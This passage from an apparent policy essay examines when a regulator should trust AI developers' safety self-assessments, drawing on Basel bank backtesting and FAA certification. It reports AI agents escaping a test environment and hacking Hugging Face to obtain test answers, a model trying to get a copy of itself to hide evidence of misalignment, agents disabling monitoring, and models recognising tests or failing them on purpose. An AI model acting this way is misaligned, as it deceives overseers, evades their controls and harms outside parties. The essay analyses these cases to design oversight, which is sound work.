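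The evaluation also had limits as oversight. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, and that it understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the work as "robust formal oversight or accountability". A regulator that relied on replication would need to ensure that the evaluator could report a bad result.

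Replication can show that a result doesn't depend on the developer's staff or on a favourable choice of method, but not that the test measures the right thing. If the developer and the evaluator both use coding tasks to judge the danger from automated AI research, they will share any error in assuming that those tasks measure it.

### When the model recognises the test

METR also found that Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Sol could therefore behave well in tests and differently in real use, as could Opus 5.5, which often seems to detect tests. Littlewood and Strigini had already warned that tests predict a program's reliability only if they reflect the conditions in which it will be used, but the programs they considered didn't detect when they were being tested.

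The rule of three shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model would do something harmful in a share p of real situations, but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share q of the tests, a clean record over n tests gives an upper bound on p of about:

3 ÷ (n × (1 − q))

After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1% if the model recognises none of them and 1% if it recognises 90%. If it recognises them all, the tests provide no evidence about real use. These figures assume the worst case, since a model that recognises a test may still behave as it would in real use.

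Evaluators can estimate q by looking for mentions of testing in the model's chain of thought, but they will miss cases where the model recognizes a test and doesn't write that down. This is a bigger concern with a model that is harder to monitor, such as GPT-6 Astra.

A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested mainly undermines tests of whether it *will* do something. It affects tests of whether the model *can* do something less, because a model can't pass a hard hacking test just by knowing that it is a test, unless it cheats. But a model could still fail deliberately, so high scores are usually better evidence of danger than low scores are of safety. This is a problem for a system that would lighten obligations based on low scores.

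One partial remedy is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. METR thinks it will become important to know whether training is just teaching models to evade monitoring. It says an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't establish this, because doing so takes deep access to the developer's internal systems. A regulator could require that access as a condition of relying on a developer's assessment of loss-of-control risk.

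### Testing safeguards against later attacks

Claims about safeguards are among the easiest to check because safeguards can fail often without causing a disaster. A developer might claim that a filter stops 99.9% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. If outside testers make 3,000 varied attempts and the filter stops them all, the data support the claim, at least for the kinds of attempts they made.

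Attackers don't pick their methods at random, though. They keep trying until something works, and someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts against a filter that stops 99.9% of them has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. They may also find a jailbreak, a way of wording or structuring requests that reliably gets past the safeguards, and the failure rate could then jump from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

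A claim with a time limit is more useful than a percentage. A developer could predict, for example, that skilled testers will need at least 200 hours to find a jailbreak that works on most dangerous questions, and that no such jailbreak will become public within six months. The regulator could pay people to look for such a jailbreak and record how long they took. After a few years, the regulator would know whether a developer's predictions about its safeguards tended to be too optimistic.

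A broken safeguard shows that one of the developer's reasons for expecting safety has failed. The regulator still doesn't know how likely a catastrophe is, because an attacker who gets past the safeguard may get a wrong answer, or lack the skill and materials to use a correct one.

### What near-misses can add

A near-miss is an incident that could have been much worse, such as an agent that breaks out of its test environment but does no damage. Near-misses are more common than catastrophes, so assessors may want to use them to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

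Counting near-misses tightens the upper bound on the rate of catastrophes only if the regulator also knows something about the steps between a near-miss and a catastrophe. Suppose developers record 300 near-misses in a year and no catastrophe. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1% on the chance that a near-miss becomes a catastrophe. At 300 near-misses a year, that is an upper bound of three catastrophes a year, which the regulator would get from a single catastrophe-free year even if it hadn't counted near-misses.

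A fall in the number of detected incidents can also be a bad sign. OpenAI told METR about incidents in its internal use of Sol, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse behaviour. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer problems, since the models might have learned to hide them. Bank supervisors don't have this problem when they count exceptions, because a trading desk can't hide a loss by learning how the count is done.

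The regulator therefore needs to know how well the developer's monitoring works, which it can test by planting incidents. If the monitors catch 80 of 100 planted incidents, they probably miss some real ones too. They could easily catch less than 80% of real incidents, which may be harder to spot than planted ones.

Near-misses are most useful for showing which barriers failed and whether they failed together. Suppose an attack has to get past a filter, then an automated monitor, then a human reviewer. About 30 trials per barrier, with no failures, are enough to show that each one fails less than one time in ten. If the failures are independent, an attack gets past all three less than one time in 1,000. Showing that directly would take about 3,000 trials, but the developer seems to have shown it with 90, at somewhat lower confidence.

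Littlewood and Strigini explain why this shortcut is dangerous. Engineers sometimes ask separate teams to write versions of the same program, hoping that one will work when another fails. Experiments found that this makes a system more reliable, but by much less than if the versions failed independently, partly because inputs that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the others. In the AI example, if the attacks that get past the filter also get past the monitor and the reviewer, the combined failure rate could be close to one in ten.

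A regulator can check whether two barriers, such as a filter and a monitor, share a weakness. If 100 out of 1,000 test attacks get past the filter and the monitor usually misses 10% of attacks, about ten of those 100 should also get past the monitor. If 60 do, the barriers share a weakness, and the developer can't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both fail.

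## Which failures should narrow or end the permission?

When a developer fails a check, the regulator has to decide how much of the permission to withdraw, if any. Bank supervisors first look for the cause, because a bad result can come from a flaw in the bank's model or from chance.

### How the Basel Committee sorted failures

In 1996, the Basel Committee sorted backtesting exceptions into four groups by cause, and recommended a different response to each.

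The Committee considered problems with a model's basic integrity the most serious. For example, an overseas office might report its positions incorrectly, or a computer might divide by 250 when it should divide by 225. If that division produces the average squared price change, the bank's volatility estimate will be about 5% too low every day until someone notices. The Committee wanted supervisors to raise the bank's capital multiplier for such errors, make sure the bank repaired the model, and consider disallowing the model if the problems were severe.

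A model can also be imprecise, for example because it leaves out a price that matters to some trades. Every model approximates, so the Committee expected most banks to have some exceptions of this kind, but it wanted a penalty when a bank's model was more prone to them than other banks' models.

Other exceptions come from bad luck or from market moves the model did not predict. Even an accurate model has some of these, so they don't necessarily mean the bank should redesign anything.

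The last group comes from trading during the day. The model forecasts the loss on the positions the bank holds in the evening. If the bank takes on a large new position the next morning and loses money, the forecast may still have been good for the positions it covered. The Committee nevertheless told supervisors to consider a penalty.

"Integrity" here means that the bank calculated the figure correctly, so even an honest mistake counts as a failure. The Committee had no category for a bank that hid its exceptions. A regulator of AI developers would need one, because the developers would supply most of its information.

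### Five triggers for an AI permission

The triggers below adapt the banking groups to AI. They are a suggestion, and no current law contains them.

| Trigger | What the regulator observes | Who is likely to find it | Likely false alarm | Proportionate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment or late reporting | The developer knew of an incident or bad test result and did not report it in time | Victims, whistleblowers, outside researchers, inspectors reading logs | Staff saw something odd but did not yet understand it | More frequent reports if merely late; loss of every permission if deliberate |
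| Breach of the developer's own framework | A release without a test or safeguard that the framework requires | Inspectors, or watchdogs reading published reports | The wording has two reasonable readings | The stricter reading applies; the domain's permission stops until the developer complies |
| Outside tests contradict the assessment | Evaluators with the same access find more danger | Government or independent evaluators | They used different tools or scoring | The more cautious result stands while someone repeats the test |
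| A safeguard fails | An attack gets past a filter, or an agent leaves its test environment | The developer's monitors, paid testers, victims | A rare flaw that any careful developer could have missed | Findings that depend on the safeguard lapse until the developer repairs and retests it |
| Harm that nobody could have foreseen | A kind of harm missing from every developer's list of risks | Victims and investigators | The harm looks predictable only in hindsight | The developer keeps its permission; all developers reassess |

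Deliberate concealment, such as falsifying tests, should normally end all of a developer's permissions. The other triggers usually affect one risk domain or one assessment method, so the response can be narrower.

A contradiction from an outside test needs particular care because tests can be wrong. Suppose evaluators check 20 of a developer's findings each year, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly contradicting a sound finding. If a single contradiction ended a permission, a developer whose findings were all sound would still have a 64% chance of losing at least one permission that year. Requiring a second, independent check to agree reduces this to about 5%. But if each check has a 70% chance of catching an unsound finding, the chance that both catch it is only 49%. It makes sense to respond mildly to the first contradiction and withdraw the permission only if the second check agrees.

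Configuration drift is roughly similar to trading during the day, since in both cases what was assessed changes afterwards. If staff switch off a model's filters or a customer connects it to new tools after the assessment, the assessment may still have been right about the version it covered. The regulator should then find out who allowed the change.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Its agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get solutions to the test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its models' role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion.

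OpenAI had already received warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI later conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led it to respond earlier.

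The safeguard trigger would clearly have fired, since the isolation failed. How severe the response should have been is less clear. The agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, which partly excuses the failure. But if OpenAI had been obliged to report the first escapes, the trigger would have fired in May, weeks before the attack. A safeguard that keeps failing after staff have noticed looks more like a broken model than like bad luck, which could explain a single failure through an unknown flaw.

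The choice of unit also depends on the cause of the failure. Several security experts blamed the test environment. Saunders's *AIPolitics 25* quotes Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, calling the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". If the environment were the only cause, the regulator could reject results from it until OpenAI rebuilt it. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools failed. A better test environment wouldn't remove a habit the models had learned, which suggests that the right unit is OpenAI's permission covering loss-of-control risk.

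It is less clear whether the permission for cyberattack risk should narrow or end. OpenAI said the incident implied that the hacking abilities it measured in tests also work in the real world, so the attack doesn't show that it had underestimated them. Its biological findings would be unaffected unless they depended on the same safeguards, which they might have. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Any finding that relied on that monitoring, in any domain, would need to be reassessed.

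State officials have sought restrictions as narrow as one kind of evaluation and as broad as all of a developer's frontier work. In an August letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop the kind of evaluation that led to the attack until it could show that it could run such tests in a controlled way. Florida's attorney general sought a court order barring OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*.

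Both would stop an activity, whereas revoking a permission only stops the regulator from relying on the developer's findings. The letter's approach protects outsiders immediately, but halting the evaluation would leave less evidence about how well OpenAI's models can hack. A regulator could instead let OpenAI run the tests in an environment that an outside team has checked.

### Could anyone have foreseen it?

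California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had called the attack "unprecedented". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, used the same word in an interview quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

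They may both be right, because the agents took a new route to a familiar kind of behaviour. A few months earlier, METR had found that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks, as LawAI notes. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also cites media reports that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to such incidents.

Since almost any disaster looks predictable afterwards, the regulator should define "unforeseen" in advance. It could treat a harm as unforeseen only if nothing of the same kind appeared in the developer's own list of risks or in any incident the developer knew about. The July attack would fail this test because of what OpenAI's staff saw in May. The first escape might have passed, though the evidence of cheating makes that doubtful. After July, no developer could claim that a similar attack was unforeseen.

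OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That is a good reason to check every lab's test environments, much as supervisors treated the exceptions of March 2020 as a problem common to many banks. But it doesn't apply to OpenAI's own decision to let the evaluation continue in June. No court has yet ruled on California's claims.

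### Late reports and misconfigured tests

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

A misconfigured evaluation is like the computer that divides by the wrong number, because the test did not run under the conditions Anthropic intended. By the Basel Committee's reasoning, this is an integrity problem even if the mistake was honest. The restriction would naturally apply to the method. A regulator would stop accepting results from that testing set-up, for every model Anthropic had assessed with it, until Anthropic corrected the configuration and repeated the tests. It would have no reason to reject Anthropic's expert ratings on biology.

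Whether Anthropic reported late depends on when the reporting period starts. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. A developer that finds an April breach in July and reports it that week would meet a 15-day deadline of this kind. But such a rule also favours developers that don't look for breaches. A regulator could also require developers to review the logs of every dangerous evaluation within, say, 30 days, and treat anything visible in them as discovered by the end of that period. A developer would then have to report an April breach by mid-June at the latest.

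A deadline can also lead to very different treatment of reports sent a day apart. OpenAI learned in August of an incident involving access to a Medicare portal and reported it on 10 September. Under a 15-day limit, the report was late if OpenAI learned of the incident before 26 August. A one-day difference shouldn't much change anyone's view of OpenAI's honesty, so a slightly late report should lead to closer supervision rather than revocation. The case for a heavier response would be stronger if OpenAI had known since the start of August and chosen to wait.

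The deadline is also useless if too few incidents must be reported. A California emergency services official said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed it anyway and now wants California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. European reporting duties may not have applied either, because the model that carried out most of the attack was an internal one that OpenAI had never placed on the market.

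A permission could have a much lower reporting threshold, such as any unauthorised access to the internet or to someone else's system. With that threshold and a 15-day limit, OpenAI would have had to report the late-May escapes by about mid-June, roughly four weeks before the attack.

Voluntary disclosure has been patchy. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI and other developers have often disclosed agent breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers discovered them. California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

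The gap between 27 and 80 doesn't prove concealment, though it looks bad. The 80 cases were not all successful attacks, and some may have been too minor to publish. For a permission, the important question would be whether the regulator had received all 80 reports on time, which is separate from what the public should see.

### An alleged breach of SB 53

The clearest allegation that a developer broke its own framework came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

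The model was the first whose cybersecurity risk OpenAI had rated as "high". The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. OpenAI did not appear to have added those safeguards before the release.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the framework required the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk comes with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation,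 so the breach remains an allegation. California's November lawsuit is for unfair competition and public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

Under the proposed triggers, this would count as a possible breach of the framework, and only OpenAI's permission for cyberattack risk would be in question. It wouldn't count as concealment, because OpenAI published its interpretation in the safety report that accompanied the model. A sensible regulator would apply the stricter reading until it had approved the other one. OpenAI would then have had to add safeguards to one model, which is a modest burden to bear for unclear drafting.

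An outside test might have been more useful than the argument about wording. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If independent evaluators had found the same of GPT-5.3-Codex, the safeguards would have been required even under OpenAI's own reading of the wording.

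The case also shows how this trigger can penalize the more candid developer. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had rated the model "high" and published the rating. A developer that rated a similar model lower would have owed no extra safeguards and attracted less attention. So the regulator needs to check low ratings at least as carefully as it enforces the duties that follow from high ones.

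### A release that OpenAI's own tests stopped

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

A case like this should not narrow or end the permission. OpenAI's assessment found a problem, and OpenAI gave up a release because of it, which is what a regulator would be relying on it to do. A rule that withdrew permission whenever a model did badly in a safety test would have punished OpenAI for running a good test and acting on the result. A bad result should count against the developer only if it contradicts the developer's earlier claims or the developer ignores it.

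The decision is only weak evidence that OpenAI's self-assessments deserve a permission. By then several states were investigating OpenAI, and it had just had another breakout, so the decision may not show what it would do without those pressures. It also isn't clear how many earlier models would have failed the same test.

A developer can also keep using a model internally after deciding not to release it. The model that did most of the damage in July was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends a new risk report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. If a permission required the same reports, the regulator would learn what the developer did with models it had decided not to release.

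### Automatic or discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger, like the Basel Committee's penalty for ten or more exceptions, is quick and hard to lobby against. A discretionary trigger lets the regulator consider the cause of a failure, but finding the cause takes time and depends on information that the developer holds.

The Hugging Face investigation had both problems. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, five weeks after it disclosed the attack. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings of May and June, which matter most for deciding whether OpenAI should have acted sooner. If a permission depended on such a review, the regulator would have to choose the period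 it covers.

Some failures take little interpretation to identify, such as missing a reporting deadline, skipping a required test, not keeping the records or refusing to let an inspector in. These can trigger a penalty automatically, as long as the first penalty is small. But judging whether a harm was foreseeable, or whether an outside test really contradicts a developer's finding, requires discretion.

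If a safeguard failed, reliance on the affected findings could stop automatically. Once the regulator understood the cause, it would decide how long the suspension lasted and how far it extended. This is close to the Committee's original approach in the amber zone.

If a safeguard fails again after the developer claims to have repaired it, the regulator should impose a wider suspension. California alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened. If that account is right, detection had improved since June, but the response still depended on someone deciding to act.

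The number of reported incidents would be a bad automatic trigger. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents a year, and one detects and reports 80 while the other detects and reports only 20. A limit of 50 would end the permission of the developer with better monitoring. California's case shows this danger, since Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", a count that came from OpenAI's own reports.

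Reporting a failure shouldn't cancel its consequences, because a developer could then report every failure without repairing any. A prompt report should protect the developer from the penalty for late reporting, but the suspension for the failed safeguard should still apply.

It can be hard to establish whether a developer found a problem before anyone else did, even if that might seem a fairer basis for leniency. OpenAI says its security team discovered the July activity internally. The 15 attorneys general say OpenAI identified its own models as the cause only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. The date a report reached the regulator would be much easier to verify.

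## What obligations apply once permission is lost?

When a trading desk loses permission to use its model, the bank has already calculated the standardised capital charge that replaces the modelled one. The Basel Committee expects banks to meet their capital requirements at the close of every business day, so the new charge can apply that same day.

This leaves the supervisor with very little to do. The bank's own staff calculate the figure, which covers the desk's existing and new positions, and the traders keep working. Supervisors can also use the standardised figures to compare models with the formula, across banks and over time, so they can learn whether the formula's results are far too high or too low before a desk has to depend on it.

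An AI developer has no such replacement ready, so someone would have to decide what the developer must do instead, and someone would have to do that work. In one aviation case, the regulator did the work itself.

### When the regulator takes over the work

Every new airliner in the United States needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that the aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to operate. Boeing employees used to issue these certificates on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On 26 November 2019, while the 737 MAX was grounded after two crashes, the FAA announced that only its own staff would issue certificates for new MAX aircraft. It did the same for the 787 on 15 February 2022 because of production problems.

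The FAA withdrew only this one task. Boeing kept its wider delegation, which the FAA (2025) renewed for three years. MAX aircraft that already had certificates also kept them, according to HMG Aerospace, so the FAA needed a separate order under a different power to keep those aircraft on the ground.

The FAA took on the job just as it became unusually large. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2019) estimated that Boeing could have 386 new MAX jets in storage by the end of that year, and the FAA said it had not considered such a backlog when it let Boeing issue certificates. The agency told the trade publication AIN (2019) that it had enough inspectors for the deliveries Boeing expected. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports that FAA staff had carried out more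 than 900 inspections by August 2023. If the inspections began in December 2020, when the audit's data on the 737 start, staff averaged about 28 a month.

The FAA also made Boeing schedule its inspections. This helped the FAA manage its inspectors' workload and reduced the pressure on Boeing's own inspectors. Boeing could previously present an aircraft to them without notice, which could put them under pressure to approve it in time for delivery.

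The change's effect on deliveries is hard to measure. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that it added to Boeing's already difficult logistics, but MAX deliveries had stopped months earlier because of the flying ban, and Boeing had paused 787 deliveries in 2020 over quality problems. From January 2024, the FAA also limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, according to Centre for Aviation's *US FAA to allow limited delegation to Boeing for airworthiness certificates* (2025). When Boeing got some of its authority back, Bloomberg (2025) reported that the decision was seen as crucial to the company's financial recovery, since Boeing wanted to build faster and had 5,600 unfilled orders. This suggests that the FAA's inspections were a constraint on deliveries.

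The FAA's inspections weren't obviously a better check than Boeing's. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of a new MAX in flight. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power* points out that Boeing had delivered the aircraft in October 2023, when the FAA was issuing all the certificates. A production photograph shows the plug closed with bolts missing. An inspector who sees the finished aircraft is looking for such faults late in the process. The blog also argues that the FAA can't reproduce Boeing's expertise, because it has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. One of the blog's readers puts Boeing's commercial engineers at under 19,000.

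The FAA had no fixed tests for restoring permission like those for trading desks. In August 2023, some of its officials asked to return the authority because they believed quality was steadily improving. The inspector general analysed the same data and found that the average number of problems per 737 inspection had risen by nearly three since December 2020. The FAA had inspected only three 787s. It said it had criteria but couldn't produce them when the auditors asked. The door plug accident happened before senior officials had approved the request.

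From 29 September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA let Boeing issue the certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, after eight months in which the FAA's findings on production quality were comparable whichever of the two issued them (FAA, 2026). By then, the FAA had kept full or partial control of MAX certificates for more than six and a half years. The trial was sensible because it compared the firm's work with the regulator's on similar aircraft, but comparable findings could also mean that both missed the same faults.

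### Fallbacks for an AI developer

A regulator could choose from at least five fallbacks for a developer that loses permission. All five are design suggestions. The answers below depend partly on whether the developer runs the model on its own computers or has released open weights, the files anyone can download to run the model.

| Fallback | Can it start at once? | Who has the staff? | Hosted models already in use | Internal use | Open weights |
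|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter safeguard tier | Yes, if the developer has already built it | Developer | Developer adds the safeguards | Needs its own isolation and monitoring rules | Users can remove many safeguards |
| Assessment by an approved outside body | No | Few qualified assessors | Stay in use during the review unless another rule applies | Assessors need access to internal systems | Useful only before release |
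| Government testing before release | Only with testers on standby | Few government specialists | Not covered | Not covered | Useful only before release |
| Restricted access | Yes, if the developer has already vetted some users | Developer | Developer removes access for other users | Only named staff use the model | Impossible after release |
| Halt | Mostly | Developer | Developer withdraws them | Developer stops training and use | Developer can stop new releases but can't recall copies |

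The stricter tier is the closest to the standardised approach. The regulator would write it for a model it assumes is dangerous, so nobody would have to measure the model's risk first. For cyberattack, it might require filters against requests to write attack code, identity checks for security professionals and strong isolation for agents that the developer runs internally.

A developer could prepare the tier while it still held the permission, as banks do with the standardised charge. It could run the filters in the background on a sample of real requests and record what they would have blocked. The regulator and the developer would then know roughly how many legitimate users the tier would affect. This would take extra computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimates its expanded monitoring adds 20%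 to the computing used to run the models it covers, though a sample would need less.

Outside assessment and government testing produce new evidence. Both take time, so a regulator using either would still need a rule for the weeks before the results arrive. Government testers might be essential for nuclear weapons risk, because some of the work needs a classified setting. For most other risks, an approved body paid by the developer could do the assessment, which would leave the regulator's few specialists free to check that body's work.

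Restricting access reduces the number of people who could misuse a model, and a developer can do it quickly if it hosts the model. It does little about a model that acts against its developer's wishes, since the developer's own staff would presumably keep their access. For loss-of-control risk, the fallback has to limit what the model can reach, such as the internet or other companies' systems.

None of these options works on open weights that people have already downloaded. A regulator could only ask the developer to warn potential victims and help them prepare. So a developer that loses a relevant permission should probably have to delay publishing weights, even where a hosted release could go ahead under the stricter tier.

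### What stopped during the 2026 pauses

OpenAI's voluntary pauses give some idea of what a halt involves, although no regulator had withdrawn permission. They affected inference (running a trained model) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for doing well).

| Start of pause | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Frontier models in research clusters, for work that could run code or use tools with internet access | Varied; many Astra workloads were still paused in mid-August | Work that OpenAI had checked, under tighter controls |
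| Summer, announced in August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, but longer for the largest planned run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days | ChatGPT and the public service for software developers |

OpenAI restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly in July, then decided workload by workload what could resume. Some workloads needed new isolation first, and the company reported "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. In effect, OpenAI was moving to a stricter safeguard tier that it hadn't finished building, so workloads that weren't ready had to stop. A developer that had built the tier beforehand could have kept more of them running.

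The September pause came after an agent escaped its network restrictions on the 20th. OpenAI first stopped the affected training run, which it decided never to resume, and then paused the other work, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, noted that customers could still use OpenAI's public products. OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October. Its figure of 11 days for the pause seems to count from the escape, so the wider pause may have been slightly shorter.

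According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, staff had to end that run by hand because the automatic stop failed. A regulator that included a halt among its fallbacks would therefore need developers to practise halting runs.

A complete halt would also stop the safety testing needed to lift it. Before OpenAI resumed training in October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. A halt therefore needs an exception for safety testing, with extra containment because the tests can be dangerous.

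OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume training. It also blocked internet access during the resumed training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities they had found in a separate review earlier in the year, including one that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A regulator that had ordered the pause would have wanted someone independent to verify them before the pause ended.

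Less detail is available about Anthropic. After its models breached outside organisations during evaluations, it moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, 北京商报 reported. It also froze the configuration of some reinforcement-learning environments and paused non-essential training. Having to move so many people suggests that staffing can be a bottleneck even when the developer does the work itself.

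These pauses show that a large developer can stop important research for a week or two and keep its business running. They are weaker evidence about a halt to sales, which would cost much more and affect customers who had done nothing wrong.

### Losing the cyber permission the day before a release

Suppose a developer plans to release a hosted model on Tuesday. It has found that the model can't carry out a serious cyberattack by itself, so it plans only light cyber safeguards. On Monday, a second independent test contradicts that finding, and the regulator withdraws the developer's permission for cyber risk. The developer keeps its permissions for biological weapons, loss of control and manipulation.

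If nobody has prepared a fallback, the regulator has two bad choices. It can allow the model's release based on a finding it no longer accepts, or block the whole release because of one risk.

A prepared tier lets the release go ahead on Tuesday with the default cyber safeguards on. The model refuses requests to write attack code, or the developer sends them to an older model, much as Anthropic does with most cyber tasks on Opus 5.5. But if the developer used the same faulty tests on the older model, sending requests there is no safer, and refusal is the better default. An approved outside body starts its own assessment the same day.

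The regulator then has to deal with the developer's other models:

- **Hosted models already in use.** If their cyber findings came from the same tests, they need the stricter tier too. The developer might get a week to apply it, because hospitals or banks may be using these models to find flaws in their own software. A model that someone is already using for attacks would need action the same day.
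- **Internal use.** The developer's staff have probably been using the new model for weeks. Agents that can run code move into isolated environments that day or stop. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI has brought a model back for limited internal use after a pause, with controls that it deliberately set conservatively and adjusted later.
- **Open weights.** If the developer had also planned to publish the new model's weights on Tuesday, that part of the release waits. For weights it has already published, it gives security teams a description of the attacks the model might help with.

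The other three permissions stay in force unless the findings behind them depend on the same faulty evidence. The developer should have to list such dependencies in advance, because they will be hard to work out reliably right after a permission is lost.

If the outside body agrees with the developer after a month, the safeguards on this model can return to the lighter level. The developer would still need to regain permission before its own findings could reduce its obligations for the next model.

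### A fallback too costly to use

Regulators may tolerate a bad assessment if the only alternative is very expensive. Suppose the new model in the example would earn $10 million a day, and the blocked cyber work accounts for 5% of that. Over a 30-day outside assessment, postponing the release would cost $300 million, while releasing it under the stricter tier would cost $15 million.

A regulator that weighed costs against benefits would use a fallback when:

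p × H × e > C

p is the chance that the developer's finding is dangerously wrong, H is the harm that would follow without a fallback, e is the share of that harm the fallback prevents, and C is the fallback's cost. Suppose H is $1 billion, postponement prevents all of the harm, and the tier prevents 80% of it. Postponement is worthwhile only if p is above 30%, but the tier is worthwhile if p is above about 1.9%. A regulator that could only postpone the release would let it go ahead even if it thought there was a 20% chance that the finding was dangerously wrong.

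A halt makes more sense for catastrophes. If the harm were $100 billion, postponement would justify its extra cost over the tier if p exceeded about 1.4%. The regulator might still hesitate, since the lost sales are certain and visible while the harm may never happen. It would also have to estimate H and e, and nobody can do that well for a catastrophe that has never occurred. The calculation therefore supports having a low-cost first step available more than it supports any particular threshold.

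The regulator's workload matters as well. When the FAA returned some authority to Boeing, one reason it gave was that this would free its inspectors to watch earlier stages of production. That may well have been good for safety, but it shows that a regulator can want its staff back whether or not the firm has fully earned its permission. An AI regulator with only enough specialists to test two models at a time would probably be reluctant to withdraw permission from a third developer.

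For this reason, government testing shouldn't be the main fallback. The developer's own staff should be able to take the first step the same day, and outside assessors should already be under contract to take the second. The regulator could then tighten the restrictions on fixed dates if the developer hadn't repaired its assessment, and order an immediate halt only if there was evidence of imminent harm.

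## How far may a self-assessment depart from the default obligations?

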